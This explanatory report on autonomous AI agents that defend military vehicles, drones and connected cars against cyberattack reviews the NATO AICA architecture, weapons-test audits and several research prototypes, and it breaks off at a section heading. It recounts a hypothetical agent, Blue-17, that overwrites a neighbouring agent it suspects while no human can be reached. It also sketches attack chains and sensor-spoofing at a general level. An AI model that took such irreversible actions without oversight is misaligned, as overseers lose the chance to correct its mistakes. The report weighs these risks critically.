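# Autonomous AI Agents that Defend Communications, Vehicles and Aircraft

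## What are defensive agents, and why put them on vehicles and radio networks?

Defensive agents are AI programs that keep communications networks, road vehicles, drones and aircraft working under attack. There are two kinds. A cyber-defence agent watches computers or a network, judges whether an intruder is at work, and acts against them. A piloting agent drives the vehicle or flies the aircraft. Much of the thinking about cyber-defence agents comes from a NATO research group that worked from 2016 to 2019 on military situations in which the people who would normally deal with an attack may be out of reach.

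*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a military vehicle in camp for routine maintenance. Someone has already loaded malware onto the maintenance computer, and when the mechanics plug that computer in, the malware copies itself into the system that controls the vehicle. It then scans for the system that handles the crew's orders and status reports, breaks into it, and tries to hijack a radio channel. The defenders catch it before the vehicle leaves camp.

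Suppose a military vehicle is on the road and the enemy is jamming its radio (drowning the signal in noise). The crew can drive and fight, but they can't read a system log or call anyone who could. The group designed AICA, its proposed agent for military platforms, for this hypothetical situation.

### The parts of a platform

A platform is the vehicle, vessel, drone or aircraft on which an agent runs. Its computers, sensors and actuators (the devices that physically move things) exchange messages over a vehicle bus, which is the platform's internal network. Several other parts hang off the bus:

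- The vehicle management system steers and propels the platform. On an uncrewed vehicle it includes the autopilot.
- The navigation system works out position and time, and passes them to the driver or autopilot.
- The communications system holds the radio and satellite links to the outside world.
- Sensors take in the surroundings, and a payload such as a camera or weapon does the job the platform was sent to do.

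One infected computer matters so much because the vehicle's computers share a bus. The malware in the example entered through vehicle management and reached the radio without leaving the vehicle. Kott and colleagues add that control systems are moving rapidly to TCP/IP, the protocols of the ordinary internet and the ones attackers know best.

A battlefield radio network has no such fixed layout, so an agent on one of its devices defends part of a network that keeps changing. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, a US military article, describes these networks as short of bandwidth and made up of many different kinds of devices, with connections that break and re-form as the devices move and the enemy interferes.

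### How an agent decides

In this literature, an agent is software that perceives its environment and acts on it to reach a goal. An observation is one thing the agent perceives, such as a changed file or a signal that somebody has touched a decoy web page. An action is anything it can do in response, such as quarantining a suspicious program or planting a fake password file that raises an alarm when opened. The state is the real condition of the computers, which the agent never sees in full and has to infer from its observations. The policy, π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. After observations o₁ to oₜ, the agent takes action aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ).

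The same vocabulary fits a piloting agent, with camera images as observations and steering commands as actions. *Features and Operation* describes a robotic vehicle that carries both kinds of agent and photographs roads and buildings for soldiers on foot. The defensive agent, a separate program, notices a software module trying to reach a website associated with malware and blocks the traffic. Kott and colleagues are firm that detecting physical misbehaviour by the vehicle is not the cyber-defence agent's job.

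In practice, the roles of cyber-defence agents and piloting agents can overlap. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018) describes a prototype at Purdue University in which researchers installed an agent on a quadcopter, then planted malicious code in the aircraft's control software and tampered with its hardware. The agent detected a variety of these attacks and took over the controls to recover, so it defended the aircraft partly by flying it. Piloting agents also need cyber-defence agents, because malware can attack them like any other software. For this reason, Kott thinks no other battlefield agent will survive without a cyber-defence agent to protect it.

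Policies come in three broad types. The oldest is the fixed playbook, a set of if-then rules that engineers write in advance. For example, a rule might cut off a computer that starts scanning the bus when it has no reason to. People can read a playbook and test every line of it, but it doesn't help against an attack that nobody wrote a rule for. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a NATO workshop in Prague, puts preprogrammed agents like this at one end of a scale of capability and agents that plan and learn at the other.

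A learned policy instead comes from training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions against simulated attacks and learns to favour those that earn the most reward. It can learn responses that no engineer thought to write down. But it needs realistic attacks to practise on, and according to the workshop report, legal and institutional restrictions can put data from real systems off limits. Developers then train the policy in simulators, and any errors in the simulator carry over into the policy.

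Language-model agents are newer than any of the NATO papers. A large language model reads alerts and logs as text, works out what is probably happening, and calls tools such as a file scanner or a firewall. It has broad knowledge of attacks that nobody trained it on specifically, but it needs a lot of computing power. According to the workshop paper, hardware for advanced agents takes space, power and cooling that mobile platforms lack. Kott ruled out sending the work to a distant computer because the enemy will interfere with the link. A smaller model can fit aboard, but it will probably be less capable. Designers can also combine different types of agent, for instance by having a learned detector trigger a fixed response.

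### The case for autonomy

Kott and the NATO group argue that defensive agents should be allowed to act without asking a person because intruders will get in, links will fail, crews lack the skill and time to respond, and attacks outpace people.

Together, the first three premises support autonomy only on a platform that is cut off. If the link holds, an expert can help from a distance, and if an expert is aboard, the link matters much less. The fourth premise applies more widely, because if attacks really do move too fast for people to respond, that is a reason for autonomy even in a fully staffed control room.

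#### Intruders will get in

The best-known evidence comes from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The report reviewed tests in which teams of friendly hackers attacked weapon systems under development. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that could have made a mission fail. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In one programme, engineers had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment.

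These were tests of real systems, so they are stronger evidence than a simulation, but they don't show how often enemies break into weapons in service. Programmes can fix flaws before the weapons enter service. Some programme officials complained that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected that, because a real attacker can spend months or years on a target and one test team had 41 hours. One system did keep remote attackers out satisfactorily, though not people with physical access to it.

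Later evidence is mixed. For fiscal 2018, the Pentagon's test office found that its hackers were having a harder time breaking into military networks, but that the defences were not improving faster than the attackers, according to ExecutiveGov's *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture*. In a GAO follow-up, auditors saw progress but also found contracts with missing or unclear security requirements, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*.

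The newest test results are in the same Pentagon office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (DOT&E, 2026). It rated six of 12 systems survivable, four not survivable and two partly survivable, and cyber weaknesses were the main reason for the failures. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems were rated survivable. The higher share in the new report may not mean that systems are better protected against hacking, because the sample is small and "survivable" also covers physical and electronic threats.

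Meanwhile, checks seem to be getting fewer and less thorough. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes were completing cybersecurity assessments before key events than a year earlier. Among programmes on a fast-track route, four of 19 had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended assessments before moving to their next stage, against three of 12 the year before. These figures don't show what the assessments found. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also reports GAO's finding that staff cuts since May 2025 limit how thoroughly the test office can investigate.

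The premise holds up fairly well, at least for US weapon systems, but it is less clear what follows from it. Many of the flaws in the 2018 audit were elementary, such as default passwords and unencrypted internal messages. The obvious remedy for a default password is to change it, and an agent installed on a platform with those flaws would be exposed to them too. The best reply is that repairs are slow. Officials in one programme told GAO that they were supposed to apply patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months, and some deployed systems can only be updated at particular locations. Platforms will therefore operate with known flaws for long periods and need some defence in the meantime.

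#### Links will fail

In ordinary cyber defence, sensors send data to a central site, where analysts and powerful software look for intruders and send back instructions. Kott argues that this often can't work in battle, because the enemy jams the radio or because the platform keeps silent to avoid detection. The NATO group assumes this and does not try to measure it.

Assuming that communications will be unreliable is reasonable for a drone near a front line, but not for a delivery van in a city. Kott expects commercial security products to keep relying on a central server and therefore to limit the autonomy of the software on each machine. Even for war, he describes communications as "limited and intermittent at best", which still allows for some contact. A link that works for a minute every hour is enough to report an alarm and receive an order, if the response to the attack can wait an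 hour.

Losing the link also causes problems for agents. The scenario in *Features and Operation* follows an agent called Blue-17, which detects malware and asks its command node for instructions. When it gets no answer, it asks two neighbouring agents. Neither replies in time, so it isolates the malware in a decoy environment on its own. One neighbour then replies late, with an invalid signature. Blue-17 concludes that the neighbour is compromised, quarantines it and overwrites it with a copy of itself. In the scenario, this is the right decision. On a jammed network, though, a late or garbled message could easily come from an agent that isn't compromised, and Blue-17 would have nobody to check with before overwriting it.

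The workshop report expresses more doubt than Kott does here. It leaves open whether agents are worth the extra training, new procedures and certification when a platform needs stable links to make quick or reliable decisions.

#### Crews lack the skill and the time

The testers in the 2018 audit also watched how operators reacted. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another was deliberately "noisy" and still went undetected. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for it. In several tests, the system logs recorded the intrusion but nobody read them. Some operators spotted the intruders and tried to block them, but the testers easily got around the block. In another case, the operators needed outside help to restore the system, and a vehicle whose communications are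 jammed can't get that help.

Another, weaker argument is that the number of devices is growing faster than the number of experts. *Features and Operation* makes this argument and cites a forecast of 200 billion connected consumer devices by 2020. That forecast proved far too high, but the imbalance is real, and GAO found the Pentagon struggling to hire and keep security staff.

But some of these failures came from the equipment, not the people. On one system, the intrusion detection software correctly flagged the testers, but it was always showing red, so operators had stopped paying attention. An agent connected to that detector would receive the same constant warnings and would have to either ignore most of them, as the operators did, or act on all of them.

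#### Attacks outpace people

The workshop report says agents must react "far faster than human reaction time", before malware can do major damage. *Features and Operation* also predicts that attacks will come too fast for people to respond. Neither gives measurements to support this, and the article says the durations in its Blue-17 timeline are only illustrative.

The test evidence suggests, if anything, that people have time to respond. The testers took an hour to break in and a day to take control, which is slow enough for an alert and competent person to intervene. The operators' main problem was that they didn't know an attack was under way. However, these were human testers with fairly basic tools, and automated malware can move much faster. The last step of an attack, such as deleting a file or shutting down a computer, can also be over in an instant, however long the preparation took.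 It seems plausible that some attacks outpace people and many don't, and the case for letting agents act without permission applies only to the fast ones.

### Why slow people don't prove the case for agents

If all four premises are true, people will often fail to stop an attack. But an agent wouldn't necessarily do better, because it can also do damage, and just as quickly.

Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder is present in one check out of every 10,000, and that a detector catches 99% of intruders but raises a false alarm on 1% of clean checks. A million checks would then produce 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. An agent that quarantined software at every alarm would be wrong about 100 times for each time it was right, however quickly it reacted. It would be worth having only if the average harm prevented by a correct quarantine were more than 100 times the average harm caused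 by a mistaken one.

Kott and colleagues accept that an agent may "break" a friendly computer or destroy important data, and say this risk has to be weighed against the death and destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. That might justify a high error rate in a tank under attack, but only a much lower one in a family car, which can usually pull over. *Features and Operation* warns that a false alarm can cut off essential communications, and suggests that an agent with low or moderate confidence could defer to a human analyst. That is sensible, but it requires a working link and spare time, and the argument for autonomy assumes that the agent has neither.

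It was also unclear whether anyone could build such an agent. In 2018 Kott wrote that operating intelligently in an environment like a real battlefield was "beyond the current state of AI". Language-model agents did not exist then, so that judgment is dated, but the comparison he wanted, with human experts, is still the right one. The first phase of the NATO group's roadmap was to end in experiments comparing an agent's plans for repairing a compromised system with those of an experienced human defender. For a jammed vehicle that standard may be too high, because the alternative to the agent would be a crew with no security training, or nobody at all. The agent would still have to do better than a simple playbook and better than leaving the system alone.

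## How does a cyber-defence agent inside a vehicle work?

In the AICA reference architecture, Kott and colleagues give a cyber-defence agent five functions: sensing and identifying the state of the world, planning and selecting an action, executing it, collaborating with other agents, and learning. The architecture is a design on paper, and they present much of it as hypothesis. They sketch possible methods for each function but leave some parts, such as how agents negotiate, to later work.

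The agent runs on the vehicle's own computers. *Features and Operation* says it should run on the same device as the operating system it protects but be separated from it in hardware. Otherwise, malware that controls the operating system could feed the agent false information. A sensor elsewhere on the network would avoid this problem, but it couldn't see the device's files.

### Sensing and identifying the state of the world

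In sensing, the agent collects network traffic, system logs, and data about the computers' files and memory. It also checks its own memory and functions for tampering. It then converts everything to a common format, merges related records and removes duplicates. It cleans messages from other agents and from headquarters the same way, because an enemy may inject false data into them. The result is a set of current observations.

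Collecting this data can reveal the agent's presence. Almost every reading requires a request to the operating system, and malware can intercept those requests. Kott and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent should sense only on demand if it needs to stay hidden, though they concede that this could also cut it off from orders.

In the next step, world state identification, the agent compares its observations with stored patterns. It checks whether it is running on a real vehicle or in a virtual machine where an attacker might be studying it. It sorts files and processes into friendly and hostile, and looks for anomalies. It then updates its estimate of the state, including "indicators of compromise", which are evidence that an intruder is present. If the state looks risky, the agent begins planning.

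The agent keeps four stores of knowledge for these comparisons and for planning:

- The world model describes the agent, the system it defends, the surroundings and the known threats, in both normal and degraded condition.
- The current state and history record how far things now deviate from normal, what happened before, and what earlier actions achieved.
- The world dynamics describe how one state tends to lead to another, with a confidence estimate for each transition.
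- The goals set out what the agent should achieve.

For a vehicle, the authors recommend a minimal version containing traffic records, logs, performance measurements, lists of normal behaviour, and an entry for each nearby device that includes the probability that it is compromised. They think engineers can define "normal" because most army systems have precise operating parameters. That seems more plausible for a vehicle bus than for an office network, but a damaged vehicle may behave abnormally even without an intruder.

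### Planning and choosing an action

Planning takes in the current state and a repertoire of possible actions. It uses two functions:

- f_a(s) gives the set of actions that are feasible in state s.
- f_w(s, a) gives the set of states that could follow if the agent takes action a in state s, possibly with a probability for each.

The planner applies f_a and f_w in turn to build a tree of possible futures. In one example, the vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed, and an unfamiliar radio transmission has appeared. f_a returns three options: do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the whole computer system. f_w then predicts that shutting down the radio may lead to a weapon malfunction. If each step has ten feasible actions with three possible outcomes each, a five-step plan has 30⁵, or about 24 million, branches, so the planner has to discard most of them unexplored.

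Action selection receives the plans one by one and compares the predicted states with the agent's goals, such as keeping data intact, protecting the crew and completing the mission. The authors give no formula for this, but the simplest would be to choose the plan p with the highest score

U(p) = Σₛ P(s | p) Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(s),

where P(s | p) is the probability that the plan leads to state s, gᵢ(s) is how well that state fulfils goal i, and wᵢ is the goal's current importance. In an emergency, the agent takes one of the first plans it receives instead of waiting for a better one. The output is an executable plan, without any steps that don't suit the circumstances and with precautions added where necessary.

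All of this depends on f_w. If f_w omits a weapon's reliance on the radio, the planner will score the plan to shut down the radio too highly. Yet in their chapter on learning, Kott and colleagues call it "extremely unlikely" that anyone can build a sufficiently complete model of how a computer or network responds to actions. They suggest learning the value of each action directly, without predicting its consequences. This avoids the need for such a model, but the agent would need a lot of experience and couldn't give an operator a prediction of what an action would do. They also suggest that the agent could experiment on a parked vehicle, for instance by closing a network port to see which service stops, but they accept that this would be inappropriate in most military situations.

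### Carrying out the action and checking the effects

Action execution receives the plan and the technical configuration of the vehicle's computers. It has administrator privileges, so it can scan for malware, restore files, remove software or set up decoys. Each action should be atomic, meaning it either finishes or changes nothing. This prevents half-replaced files, but it can't undo the harm done if the agent shuts down a radio when the crew needs it.

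The agent then checks whether each action was done, not done or wrongly done (execution monitoring) and whether the vehicle's systems changed for the better (effects monitoring). The two checks can give different results. In one example, an agent deletes an unexpected file and confirms that it has gone, but then detects traffic to the enemy's command server. When either check finds a problem, the agent can adjust how it carries out the plan, return to planning or consult others. The 2019 design doesn't specify how to revise a plan already under way.

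### Collaborating and learning

An agent can ask for help when it can't reach a conclusion alone or lacks the computing power for a task. It takes in data from other agents, a command node or a human operator, and sends out warnings, requests and proposals. The agents first authenticate one another and exchange lists of their services and spare capacity. If agent A discovers a malicious service that agent B also runs and warns B, B can stop the service immediately, finish its current plan first, agree to stop the service on condition that A takes over one of B's tasks, or ignore the warning.

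Asking for help takes time. In an illustrative timeline, Blue-17, the agent from the previous section that couldn't reach its command node, suspects malware after 0.2 seconds. It spends nearly ten seconds waiting for replies and acts only at 12 seconds. The architecture therefore requires every agent to be able to work alone.

Learning takes in the agent's actions, its observations and the results, and updates its stored knowledge. Kott and colleagues divide experience into episodes of the form

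E = ({(a₁, e₁), …, (aₙ, eₙ)}, V),

where each a is an action, each e is what the agent observed, and V is the value of the state at the end. The simplest way to use these episodes is to look for a precedent. Suppose the agent has just taken actions 13 and 76 and wants an outcome worth at least 0.75. It finds an old episode in which actions 13, 76, 6 and 52 led to a value of 0.83, so it now takes actions 6 and 52. The obvious weakness is that two very different attacks could begin with the same two checks. The authors acknowledge that the example is highly simplified and ignores what the agent observed. They also sketch a neural network that takes in recent observations as well as actions and estimates the value of each possible next action.

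The research leaves open how much an agent should learn during a mission. It could learn nothing, record attacks for later study, or change its behaviour as it goes. The last option might help against new malware, but the agent in the field would no longer be the one that engineers had tested.

### The maintenance malware, step by step

Kott and colleagues present two hypothetical scenarios involving the infected maintenance computer. In the one from the previous section, the vehicle is still in camp. In the other, the malware becomes active on the battlefield. The battlefield scenario describes what the agent senses and concludes at each stage. The "battle management system" in the table handles the crew's orders and status reports.

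| Event | What the agent senses | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Malware enters the vehicle management system | Nothing | Nothing |
| Malware tries to enter the battle management system | A connection between the two systems | The connection is abnormal, and both systems may be compromised |
| Malware takes over the battle management system | An integrity violation | The battle management system is more likely to be compromised |
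| Malware tries to enter the communications system | A connection from vehicle management to communications | Both systems are suspect, vehicle management more strongly |
| Malware takes over the communications system | Nothing | Nothing |
| The vehicle management system malfunctions | Abnormal responses from the vehicle | Vehicle management is compromised, with the highest probability so far |

The agent misses both the original infection and the takeover of the radio. By the time it is most confident about vehicle management, the malware controls three systems, including the one the crew would use to call for help. The agent would have done better to act on the first abnormal connection, but acting on such weak evidence would have risked a false alarm.

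This version stops at detection. In the camp version, the agents act early and the outcome is much better. The agent in vehicle management detects the malware scanning for open ports and warns the agents in the other systems. When the malware changes a file in battle management, the agent there detects that nobody had authorised the change or scheduled maintenance. The communications agent has now received two warnings, so it rejects configuration changes made without higher privileges, and the malware can't hijack the radio channel. The agents then isolate their systems and start recovery, and the logs indicate that the maintenance computer was the likely source.

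But the camp is an easy place to defend. The vehicle is stationary, so isolating its systems causes little disruption, and mechanics are nearby. The link to headquarters also happens to work. The alerts depend on it, and they travel through battle management and communications, the malware's next two targets.

### What the agent doesn't look for

The last row of the table shows a gap in the agent's scope. The strongest evidence that vehicle management has been compromised is that the vehicle responds abnormally, but the agent relies on other systems or people to notice this. If they don't report it, or if the crew blames a mechanical fault, the agent has only weaker evidence.

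Some attacks involve no malicious code on the vehicle. For example, false satellite signals can mislead a navigation system whose software is working as designed. An agent that looks for injected code would probably find nothing wrong, even as the vehicle drove off course.

Dividing the work this way seems reasonable, because telling a skid from a sabotaged brake command requires a model of the vehicle's physics, which the control system may already have and the cyber-defence agent would otherwise not need. But the two systems would then have to share their findings, and neither should treat the lack of a report from the other as proof that nothing is wrong.

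### One master agent or a network of equals

A vehicle can have one master agent or several equal ones. A master agent makes the decisions, while simple client programs on each subsystem send it data and carry out its commands. With equal agents, each subsystem has its own complete agent, and the agents work out a joint response.

The master is a single point of failure. If malware disables it, the clients stop receiving instructions, and if malware takes control of it, they may carry out the intruder's commands. Equal agents can keep protecting their own subsystems even when they lose contact with each other, but they are harder to coordinate. If one of six agents is the master, it needs five channels, whereas six equal agents form 15 pairs that might need to communicate. Equal agents may also interfere with each other, for instance if one isolates the radio while another is using it to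 send an alert.

Kott and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the clients are full copies of the master and can take over if it fails. This protects against a crash but less well against an intruder, because all the copies share the same flaws. In a chapter of Kott's handbook on these agents, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (2023), S. Xu recommends varying the implementation for this reason.

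Within one vehicle, a network of equal agents seems practical, since they can communicate over the bus even when the enemy jams the radio. The worked example uses this arrangement. However, according to an appendix to the architecture, agents on mobile platforms are expected to sit at one central point, because getting intelligent software accredited across every subsystem would be difficult.

### What researchers have built

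*Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023), a chapter in Kott's handbook, describes the first implementation, AICAproto21. An international group built it in 2021 under NATO's communications agency. The demonstration ran in Linux containers, which are isolated packages of software on one computer.

One container acted as the attacker and scanned a web server for open ports. An off-the-shelf intrusion detection system logged the scan, and the agent read the log. The agent then looked up a response in its knowledge base, where the only option was to redirect the attacker to a honeypot (a decoy server). After checking this against its rules, the agent told the web server to redirect all traffic from the attacker's address for five minutes. Anyone browsing from that address then saw the decoy's page.

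The demonstration followed a fixed playbook. The learning module was an empty placeholder, and the agents didn't collaborate with each other and had no competing plans to choose from. The developers tested the agents only on Linux, not on a vehicle. They admit that it isn't realistic for the target to do the redirecting, and malware that already controlled the server could presumably have blocked the instruction. The demonstration shows that the parts of the architecture can work together, but not that an agent can recognise an unfamiliar attack or choose a good response.

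The prototype may also need more computing resources than small platforms have. Blakely and colleagues warn that running several containers at once could strain a low-power drone. A single purpose-built program would probably use fewer resources but take more work to develop.

A prototype of the agent faced human opponents in 2022 at NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise in Estonia. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes six teams that defended networks supported by simulated power grids while trying to disrupt one another. The organisers gave the prototype to three teams at random, then measured how long systems stayed up and asked the teams for their views. Random assignment makes the comparison fairer, but with only three teams on each side, differences in skill could easily hide or exaggerate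 the agent's effect. The exercise also showed that the agent needed better automated responses and better interaction with operators.

The US Argonne National Laboratory, which developed this version, says the agent mapped the relationships between attacks, network traffic and targets, and advised users on what to do next. This is useful, but defending a vehicle that nobody can reach is a different job. The US Department of Homeland Security later funded further development, according to SoS-VO's *International Experts Put Argonne's Cybersecurity Defense Software Through the Wringer*.

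It isn't clear that anyone has since put an AICA agent on a vehicle. A separate British programme comes closer to the original aim. It aims to develop military platforms that defend and repair themselves, according to *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2025), a newsletter from Frazer-Nash, the engineering firm that leads part of the work. When the programme entered its final year in February 2025, several concepts were ready for use, though as support for human defenders. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, an earlier study from Georgetown University, found no autonomous cyber-defence system in operational use and expected the first to be years away.

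### The hardest research problems

In 2019, Kott and colleagues thought the techniques they needed were not far beyond existing research. Their roadmap allowed eight or nine years, so work started at once would have finished in 2027 or 2028. In the middle phase, they planned to produce an agent that could recover from a significant change in the enemy's malware after a few attempts at learning. In the last phase, groups of agents would defeat an attack that none could handle alone. The 2021 prototype was far from both milestones because it had neither learning nor collaboration between agents.

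The paper lists research problems for every part of the design. Several come from the limits of the platform, because the agent has to fit analysis tools, planning methods and a store of past experience into a program small enough to stay hidden. Others concern groups of agents, which must identify friends, agree on a response and cope when members drop out. Open questions also include how people should set an agent's goals and when they should be able to overrule it.

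Predicting the effects of an action may be the hardest of these problems, because the planner can't compare responses without it. The paper raises the question of whether an isolated agent can learn how its environment behaves. Language models have probably made this easier, since they contain broad knowledge of what common software does and what tends to break when it stops. But that knowledge doesn't automatically include how a particular vehicle's systems depend on each other, which the agent needs to know before it shuts anything down.

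Testing an agent is nearly as difficult. Kott and colleagues ask whether the usual verification methods apply to an agent's knowledge, and how to measure the performance of a group of agents before approving it for service. Engineers can test a fixed program against its specification, but an agent's choices also depend on its stored model, which may be wrong or out of date and changes as the agent learns.

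## How does an agent choose a response while the vehicle is moving?

When malware gets into an office computer, the usual response is to disconnect the computer from the network. This stops the malware from spreading, and the owner loses only an afternoon's work. On a moving vehicle, the suspect computer may control the brakes or supply navigation data, so disconnecting it could cause the crash the attacker wanted. An agent on a vehicle therefore also needs less disruptive responses, and it has to choose among them in a fraction of a second.

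### Why the office remedy can crash a vehicle

According to *REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024), a car under attack today reports to a security centre and waits for a fix, which can take days or weeks. Until then, it must either keep driving with a compromised part or do without the part. Neither is acceptable if the part is crucial.

Blocking suspicious messages carries a similar risk. Cheah, Stone and colleagues point out in *Towards autonomous cyber-defence* that an emergency-brake signal is always an anomaly but may well be genuine, and that filtering out engine-control messages can be dangerous.

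Cars that broadcast their position and braking to each other ten times a second have the same difficulty. A fake braking alert can make the car behind brake needlessly, but an agent that drops a real alert removes a warning. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) proposes an onboard agent that has 10 milliseconds to accept a message, drop it, quarantine it or, if unsure, pass it to a roadside computer. The roadside computer then has up to 50 milliseconds to compare the message with what other vehicles report. The design is untested, and it doesn't help much on a road with no roadside computers, where the agent would have to settle the hardest cases alone.

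The best evidence on blanket cut-offs comes from drones. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which two of a drone's five types of sensor were fed false readings. An existing recovery method then ignored all five and steered using the drone's recorded history. During take-off, the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10, because the method had no reading to show that the drone was already high enough. During a second attack, the drone took about 20 seconds longer than planned to land and came down 15 metres from the target.

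The researchers' own system, DeLorean, works out which sensors are giving false readings and ignores only those. In simulation, every mission using DeLorean succeeded when the attack hit one, two or three types of sensor, compared with 84–90% for the method that ignored all sensors. When the attack hit all five types, both methods succeeded 82% of the time, since DeLorean had no good sensors left. On three real drones and a rover, DeLorean succeeded every time when the attack hit up to three types of sensor and 80% of the time when it hit all five. The attacks on the real vehicles changed the readings in software rather than using radio or sound signals.

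But when an attack hit three or more types of sensor, ignoring every sensor was safer than using either of two older methods, which try to correct for the attack with a predictive model of the vehicle. In simulated missions with such attacks, vehicles using the older methods always crashed. Vehicles that ignored every sensor never crashed when three types were attacked, and crashed 4% of the time when four or five were. If an agent can't tell which sensors to trust, it may be right to ignore them all, provided the vehicle can steer for a while without them.

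Hamad's group and Cheah's group each built a system that chooses among several responses. *CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) describes a third, which uses language models.

| System | How it chooses a response | What its developers tested |
|---|---|---|
| REACT | Scores the attack's impact and each response's cost and benefit | Choices for two attacks, computed on a small computer |
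| Co-Decyber | Trains small agents that each control one type of action | Defence of a simulated truck convoy |
| CyberLLM | A language model picks a level of response and a guard checks each step | Detection of flaws in source code |

### REACT: scoring the attack against the response

The intrusion detection system reports which part is affected and which of five results the attack has had: false information, disrupted timing, leaked information, an unavailable system or altered behaviour. REACT then lists suitable responses from a catalogue of 33, without needing to identify the exact attack. The responses include restarting a device, using a backup source of data, entering a safe mode and isolating a part.

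It scores the attack's impact as

I = w_S S + w_F F + w_O O + w_P P + w_E E,

where S, F, O and P are the harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy, and E stands for the surroundings. Each takes the value 0, 1, 10 or 100, and the weights w set how much each one counts. In the prototype, E depends only on speed: it is 0 below 30 km/h and rises in steps to 100 at 75 km/h.

Each response has a cost and a benefit:

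- The cost is c = w_A A + w_Perf Perf, where A is the loss of availability and Perf is the loss of performance.
- The benefit b uses the same four kinds of harm as the impact score, but leaves out E.

Hamad and colleagues compared three ways to choose a response. The first selects the response with the highest benefit among those whose cost is below the impact of the attack. The second selects the lowest-cost response under the same limit. The third combines cost and benefit into one weighted score.

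After choosing a response, REACT checks whether it is possible, for example whether the car has a backup sensor to switch to. If not, REACT tries the next one, with "no action" as the last resort. After applying a response, it uses the detector to check whether the attack has stopped. If the attack continues, REACT divides the response's benefit scores by ten and chooses again. After a success, it randomly varies the weights by up to 20% so that an attacker can't easily predict its next response.

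REACT was tested on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, against two attacks. In one, doctored camera input affected the acceleration control of a car travelling at 70 km/h. In the other, the entertainment system of a stationary car leaked information, which could be the first step towards attacking a more important system. Even the slowest method took only about 30 milliseconds on average to choose a response, during which a car at 70 km/h travels about 60 centimetres. That time doesn't include detecting the attack or carrying out the response.

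For the camera attack, the highest-benefit method chose a safe mode, which seems sensible, and the researchers preferred this method overall. The lowest-cost method tended to choose mild measures that might not fix the problem, and the weighted-score method sometimes chose a response that cost more than the attack.

Each method chose the same response to the camera attack whether the car was stationary or moving at 50 or 100 km/h, even though the attack's score rose from 200 to 210 to 300. Hamad and colleagues attribute this to the other harms, which were so large that speed hardly mattered.

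In REACT's formulas, speed affects only I, the upper limit on cost. Driving faster therefore lets REACT consider higher-cost responses, but doesn't change the cost of each response. This seems to be a problem, because restarting the acceleration control has the same cost in a car park as on a motorway, where it could kill someone. When the researchers set REACT to treat its responses to the camera attack as repeated failures, its later choices included terminating a process in the acceleration control. Engineers could fix this by making costs rise with speed, or by allowing some responses only when the vehicle is stationary.

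The test also assumed that the detector was reliable, and nobody carried out the chosen responses on a vehicle. The test shows that a cheap computer can compare responses quickly enough to be useful, but the quality of its choices depends on scores that experts have to supply.

### Co-Decyber: recovering a diverted convoy

Co-Decyber learns its responses from simulated missions. The engineering firm Cambridge Consultants developed it for the British programme on self-defending military platforms. In the simulation, a crewed lead vehicle takes cargo from a rear base to a forward base, and an automated vehicle follows its path. An insider hijacks one of the lead vehicle's modules, such as the media system, and uses it to send false position messages over the vehicle bus, although the satellite signals are genuine. The navigation module accepts the false messages, so the lead vehicle goes the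 wrong way and the automated vehicle follows it.

The researchers used an attack-defence tree to list the actions the agents should be able to take. The tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top, the steps towards it below, and possible defences attached to the steps. Here the attacker's goal is to divert the convoy, and the steps are to hijack a module, reset the vehicle's motion tracking and send false positions. The defences include blocking the module's messages, cutting its power and disconnecting its network port. The researchers didn't use the tree to calculate anything.

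Each type of action has its own small agent, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. One agent controls which modules may publish which messages, and others control network ports, a firewall, power and the navigation reset. Each agent estimates Q_s(a), the expected future reward from action a in situation s, and takes the action with the highest value. When several agents protect the same module, a higher-level agent chooses between them. This structure lets engineers reuse a small agent elsewhere without retraining it.

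The reward depends on how the mission ends:

| Outcome for each vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|
| Arrives on time with its cargo | 5 |
| Arrives late with its cargo | 4 |
| Arrives without its cargo | 2 |
| Doesn't arrive | 0 |

An agent earns nothing if it defeats the intruder but strands the truck, so it has a reason not to use the office remedy carelessly.

#### Why recovery takes two steps

Real navigation systems filter out noise, and the simulated one rejects any position too far from its current estimate. Suppose the filter rejects jumps of more than 100 metres, and the attack has moved the estimate two kilometres from the truth. Blocking the false messages stops the error from growing, but the filter now rejects the true positions because they are too far from the estimate, so the navigation module has to discard its estimate and start again.

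One agent also has to block the source of the false messages before another resets the navigation module. If the messages are still arriving during the reset, the module may accept them again. In an easier version of the simulation, without the filter, blocking the source was enough.

#### What the agents achieved

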